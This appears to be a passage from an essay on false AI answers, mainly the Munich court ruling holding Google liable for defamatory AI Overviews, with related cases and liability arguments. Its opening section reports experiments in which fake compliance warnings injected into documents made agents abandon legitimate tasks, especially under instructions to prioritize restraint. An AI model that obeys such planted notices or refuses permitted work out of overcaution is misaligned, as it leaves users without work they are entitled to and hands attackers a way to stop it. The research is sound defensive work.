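General caution also makes it easier for attackers to stop an agent with a false notice. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) inserted invented compliance warnings into documents that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks. The warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash in 9.8% of the tasks under ordinary instructions and in 86.3% when an added instruction told it to prioritize restraint. The rate rose from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Without a fake warning, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks under either set of instructions, so an operator who tested only ordinary work would have seen no harm from the added instruction.

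Xiao then labeled each source by how far the agent should trust it and told the agents to check warnings against official records. On 15 document tasks, completion rose from 13% to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. In a second setting, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Xiao supplied the trust labels, but a real operator would have to produce and protect them. An attacker who could change the official record could still stop the agent.

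An agent that refuses a false notice may also leave a real task undone. Ahmed and colleagues tested agents with phishing emails about genuine pending business, such as an account that did need attention. The correct address was available in the agent's records or an earlier email. Across models, agents avoided the fake site and completed the task through the real one in 0% to 27.7% of cases.

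## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Unlike source lists, curated collections and warnings, which try to stop a false claim before anyone acts on it, legal liability comes after the answer has appeared. It protects people only if it makes the next error expensive enough for the operator to prevent. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court Munich I ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about two publishers. According to PPC Land, a news site on online advertising, no German court had previously held Google directly responsible for defamatory text in an AI Overview. The judgment, LG München I (2026), also responds to Google's argument that readers can check the links.

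### Two publishers and the word "scam"

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24", the online shop of a Munich publishing group, together with the German word for scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the group lured customers into subscription traps, kept demanding money after they had paid, and often changed its name and web address. The overview also told readers what they could do about the alleged scam and named a subsidiary of the group, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. An overview six days later added that the group billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never taken place.

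The AI had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source cited in both overviews was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and it did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the two businesses or accused the publishers of changing names. To catch the error, someone who clicked the first link would have had to notice that an article about a real scam never named the publishers, and a person skimming it could easily have taken it as confirmation.

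The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied by email that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

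The court issued a preliminary injunction, a quick order that requires evidence making a claim credible but not full proof. It prohibits eight statements about the publishing group and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is not limited to Germany. The publishers had not asked for damages. Google had to pay 80% of the costs. The court refused to ban two statements. The first was that the group worked with a debt collector, which was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The second did not appear in either overview.

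### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who causes an infringement directly and someone who only contributes to it. A court can order either one to stop without finding them at fault. Search engines normally count as contributors. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that they need to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages they list.

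The Munich court put Google in the first group, for several reasons:

1. The overview summarized its sources in its own words and under its own headings, and it answered the question with a "yes". Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
2. Above all, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
3. People can use the internet without AI Overviews, because ordinary links already make the flood of information manageable.
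4. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their authors.
5. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody might answer for a falsehood that takes some work to detect.

Google had also cited a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, which held that suggested search terms are the search engine's own content but made the operator responsible only once it knew of a violation. The Munich court replied that an overview goes further, because it writes an answer instead of a question. For similar reasons, Google could not rely on the EU's Digital Services Act, which partly shields companies from liability for hosting other people's content.

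It is less clear how much Google must do before anyone complains. The court considered whether a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but it did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. It did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), thinks this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than whether the overview counts as their own statement. That seems right, because a company can accept being called the author if it only has to react to complaints, but checking every answer in advance would change how the product works.

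The ruling also applies to claims that the model did not make up. Some of the accusations, such as the failure to unlock paid digital content, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted these claims by rewording them. Because the claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough to do so. An operator may therefore be liable for a false claim that its AI repeated accurately from a web page.

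### "Not blindly trusted"

At the hearing, Google argued that users can follow the links and know they need to, because AI-generated information should not be blindly trusted. The court accepted that this might be true but held that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse it. German press law already protects people against headlines that can be understood without the article, since many readers see only the front page. The court applied the same rule to overviews, which can be understood on their own and contain no hint that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

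Evidence that people rarely click on the links in an overview supports the court. The false statement was also hard to catch by clicking. Google nevertheless repeated the argument after the ruling, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The company said that overviews are designed to reflect information on the web, that they can miss context, as search results can, and that "people can dig deeper and verify".

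PPC Land reports that Google also relied on the label marking the text as AI-generated, but the judgment records only the argument about links and users' general knowledge. This matters to companies that hope a disclaimer will protect them, because the court did not have to rule on a prominent warning. It cited the lack of one as a reason readers had no cause to check. A clear notice might therefore weaken that part of the reasoning, but the false statement would still be Google's own, and the injunction does not depend on whether anyone believed it.

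### Appeal and later rulings

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported Google's decision on June 12. No report of an appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026, and the injunction applies in the meantime. German procedure does not allow injunction cases to go to the Federal Court of Justice, so this case is unlikely to settle the question for the whole country. A case in Hamm might, because the appeals court there based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). Courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had also accepted in 2025 that operators can be liable for AI answers, though the Frankfurt court found that the overview in its case was not false.

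On September 24, a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, which concerned a doctor and former professor. Searching for his name together with the German word for being suspended from work produced a detailed answer in AI Mode that attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which belonged to a different former professor. Google refused to act on his complaint. The court found that Google could easily have checked, since its own AI would have recognized the error if shown the doctor's objections.

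That last point is doubtful as a general method, because models can give up correct answers when a user insists, as Basta and colleagues found. An AI that accepted every objection would also delete true statements when a convicted fraudster complained. It is safer to compare the text with its sources, the check that the Munich court described.

Vetrugno sees the rulings as converging, but a Berlin court had ruled the other way on June 1. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court saw the texts as merely a new format for search results. It held that an ordinary user expects a summary of other people's pages, not Google's own content, and that the links make this clear without a disclaimer.

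The perfume company's reliance on trademark law explains part of the conflict. The company had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, not merely that Google wrote the text, and the truth of the text did not decide the case. But the courts also disagreed about how much influence Google had. The Munich court found that only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the answer, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what third parties had published. The Berlin description fits an overview that summarizes its sources faithfully, but not one that accuses a publisher of things no source mentions.

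### Disclaimers in other courts

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) is the clearest case of a disclaimer helping an AI company in court. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation, and a state court in Georgia dismissed the suit. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong. The journalist had checked the claim, quickly found that it was false, and never published it.

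Much of the difference between *Walters* and the Munich ruling comes from the facts. The false answer about Walters was read by one skeptical professional who had access to the real complaint, whereas anyone searching for the German publishers could have seen the overview, and its sources did not reveal the error. The law also differs, because Walters sought damages and had to show that OpenAI was at fault, which the court found it was not, while the publishers only wanted Google to stop. *Walters* therefore doesn't establish that a disclaimer would protect a company whose false answer reached the public and cost someone business. PPC Land mentions a suit closer to the Munich case, in which the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general.

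*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a reader of false information rather than a person it described. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the answer, did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt could have found the error by following the link, but the tribunal ruled that he had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected the claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded him about C$812 including interest and fees.

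| Case | Who sued | What a check would have shown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The customer who believed the answer | The correct policy, one click away | Airline liable |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | The man the answer accused | The error, which the reader found | OpenAI not liable |
| LG München I | The companies the overview accused | A page that did not mention them | Google liable |
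| LG Berlin II | A seller of brand perfumes | Accuracy was not the issue | Google not liable |

Checking the answer would have been easiest in *Moffatt*, but the airline still lost. An airline is expected to know its own rules, and Moffatt was its customer. Google's users have a weaker relationship with the company, so a tribunal might well treat someone who followed a wrong overview differently.

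A rule that let operators avoid liability with a disclaimer would also reward a measure that made little difference in several experiments.

### The duty to teach AI literacy

Google's defense assumes that people know how AI answers go wrong. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, covers such knowledge. It required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others who operate the systems for them had sufficient AI literacy. The level required depended on people's training and on where they used the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that governments and the Commission itself should instead encourage companies to do this, as part of the package that led to the 2026 amendments.

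Even the stricter wording would not have helped people who searched for the publishers, because they are not Google's staff. The Act does require labels for the public, but these labels show only that a machine wrote the text. The law therefore never required Google to give the public the knowledge that Google relied on in court.

AI literacy could still prevent some errors at work, since familiarity with AI terms seemed to help the volunteers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. But courts have sanctioned lawyers from firms with AI policies, so training does not guarantee care. Training its staff also gives a company no defense if its chatbot defames someone. The Munich court held that the AI Act's complaint procedure adds to private lawsuits and does not replace them.

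### Does liability put the cost in the right place?

The main argument for operator liability is economic. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If carefully checking one overview takes ten minutes, 1,000 readers would need about 167 hours in total, and most would never check. Google writes the overview and has the source pages, so it could have a language model compare them before publishing the overview, as Xu and colleagues did afterwards.

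The check would have caught the false link between the publishers and the other companies, but not bixonimania or the hot-dog champion, because the pages did contain those claims. To catch that kind of error, the operator has to judge the source, which is harder and more expensive. The argument from cost is therefore strongest for claims the model added itself. The Munich ruling covers both kinds of error, as its treatment of the customer reviews shows.

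There is little evidence on whether liability reduces errors. The later overview that distinguished the publishers from the dubious company is encouraging, but it concerns one query, and the change may have had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order covers a few statements about two companies, and Google faces a fine only if it repeats them. The ruling therefore gives Google little incentive to improve its other answers unless many more people sue or Google expects them to.

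Critics worry instead that the ruling puts too much pressure on providers. Grünecker argues that treating every generated text as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Google has a reason to over-moderate, because companies can sue over a false warning but nobody can sue over a justified warning that Google never displayed. Suppose that 100 overviews each warn people about a company, and that 90 of the warnings are justified and ten are false. If checking is expensive, the safest course for Google is to show no overview for such searches, which would remove nine true warnings for each false one.

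The Munich order may already have removed some true information. Google had submitted customer reviews complaining of unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders, and some of those customers were probably right. The court treated the overview's corresponding statements as untrue because Google could not prove them. It objected that Google had turned the complaints into its own claims, so an overview that attributed them to reviewers on a named site might have fared better. Attribution would preserve the information and help readers judge how far to trust it.

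Overblocking also does less harm here than it would in a chatbot that shows no list of links, because the search results remain. Someone who searches for a company and the word "scam" would lose a quick answer but could still read the reviews. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people were just as satisfied without the overviews.

The more drastic prediction is that companies will withdraw their AI features. Google suggested at the Munich hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence, and the court gave the claim no weight. Three months later, AI Mode in Germany was still answering questions about the Aachen doctor. But a single injunction is a weak test of the prediction, and a small company could be less able than Google to afford lawsuits.

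A better objection is that liability protects only people who find out about the falsehood and can prove it. The Aachen doctor learned of the answer because a colleague happened to see it. AI answers also change from one search to the next, so Pfitzer advises people to take screenshots showing the search terms, date and time. The doctor got a court order within four weeks of the first complaint, which is fast, but he could afford a lawyer and could swear to the facts of his own career. Someone whose name a chatbot confuses with a criminal's may stop getting replies to job applications and never know why.

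The gap is widest for falsehoods that harm nobody's reputation. No patient could use the Munich ruling against a chatbot that diagnosed bixonimania, since a disease has no personality rights. The women in the 49ers case would have the same problem, because the false answers flattered Daejon Love and hurt the people who believed them. Unfair-competition law, the basis of the Hamm ruling, could reach further because it also protects consumers from misleading commercial statements. *Moffatt* offers readers a more direct remedy, but Moffatt's claim rested on a company's statement to its own customer about its own fares.
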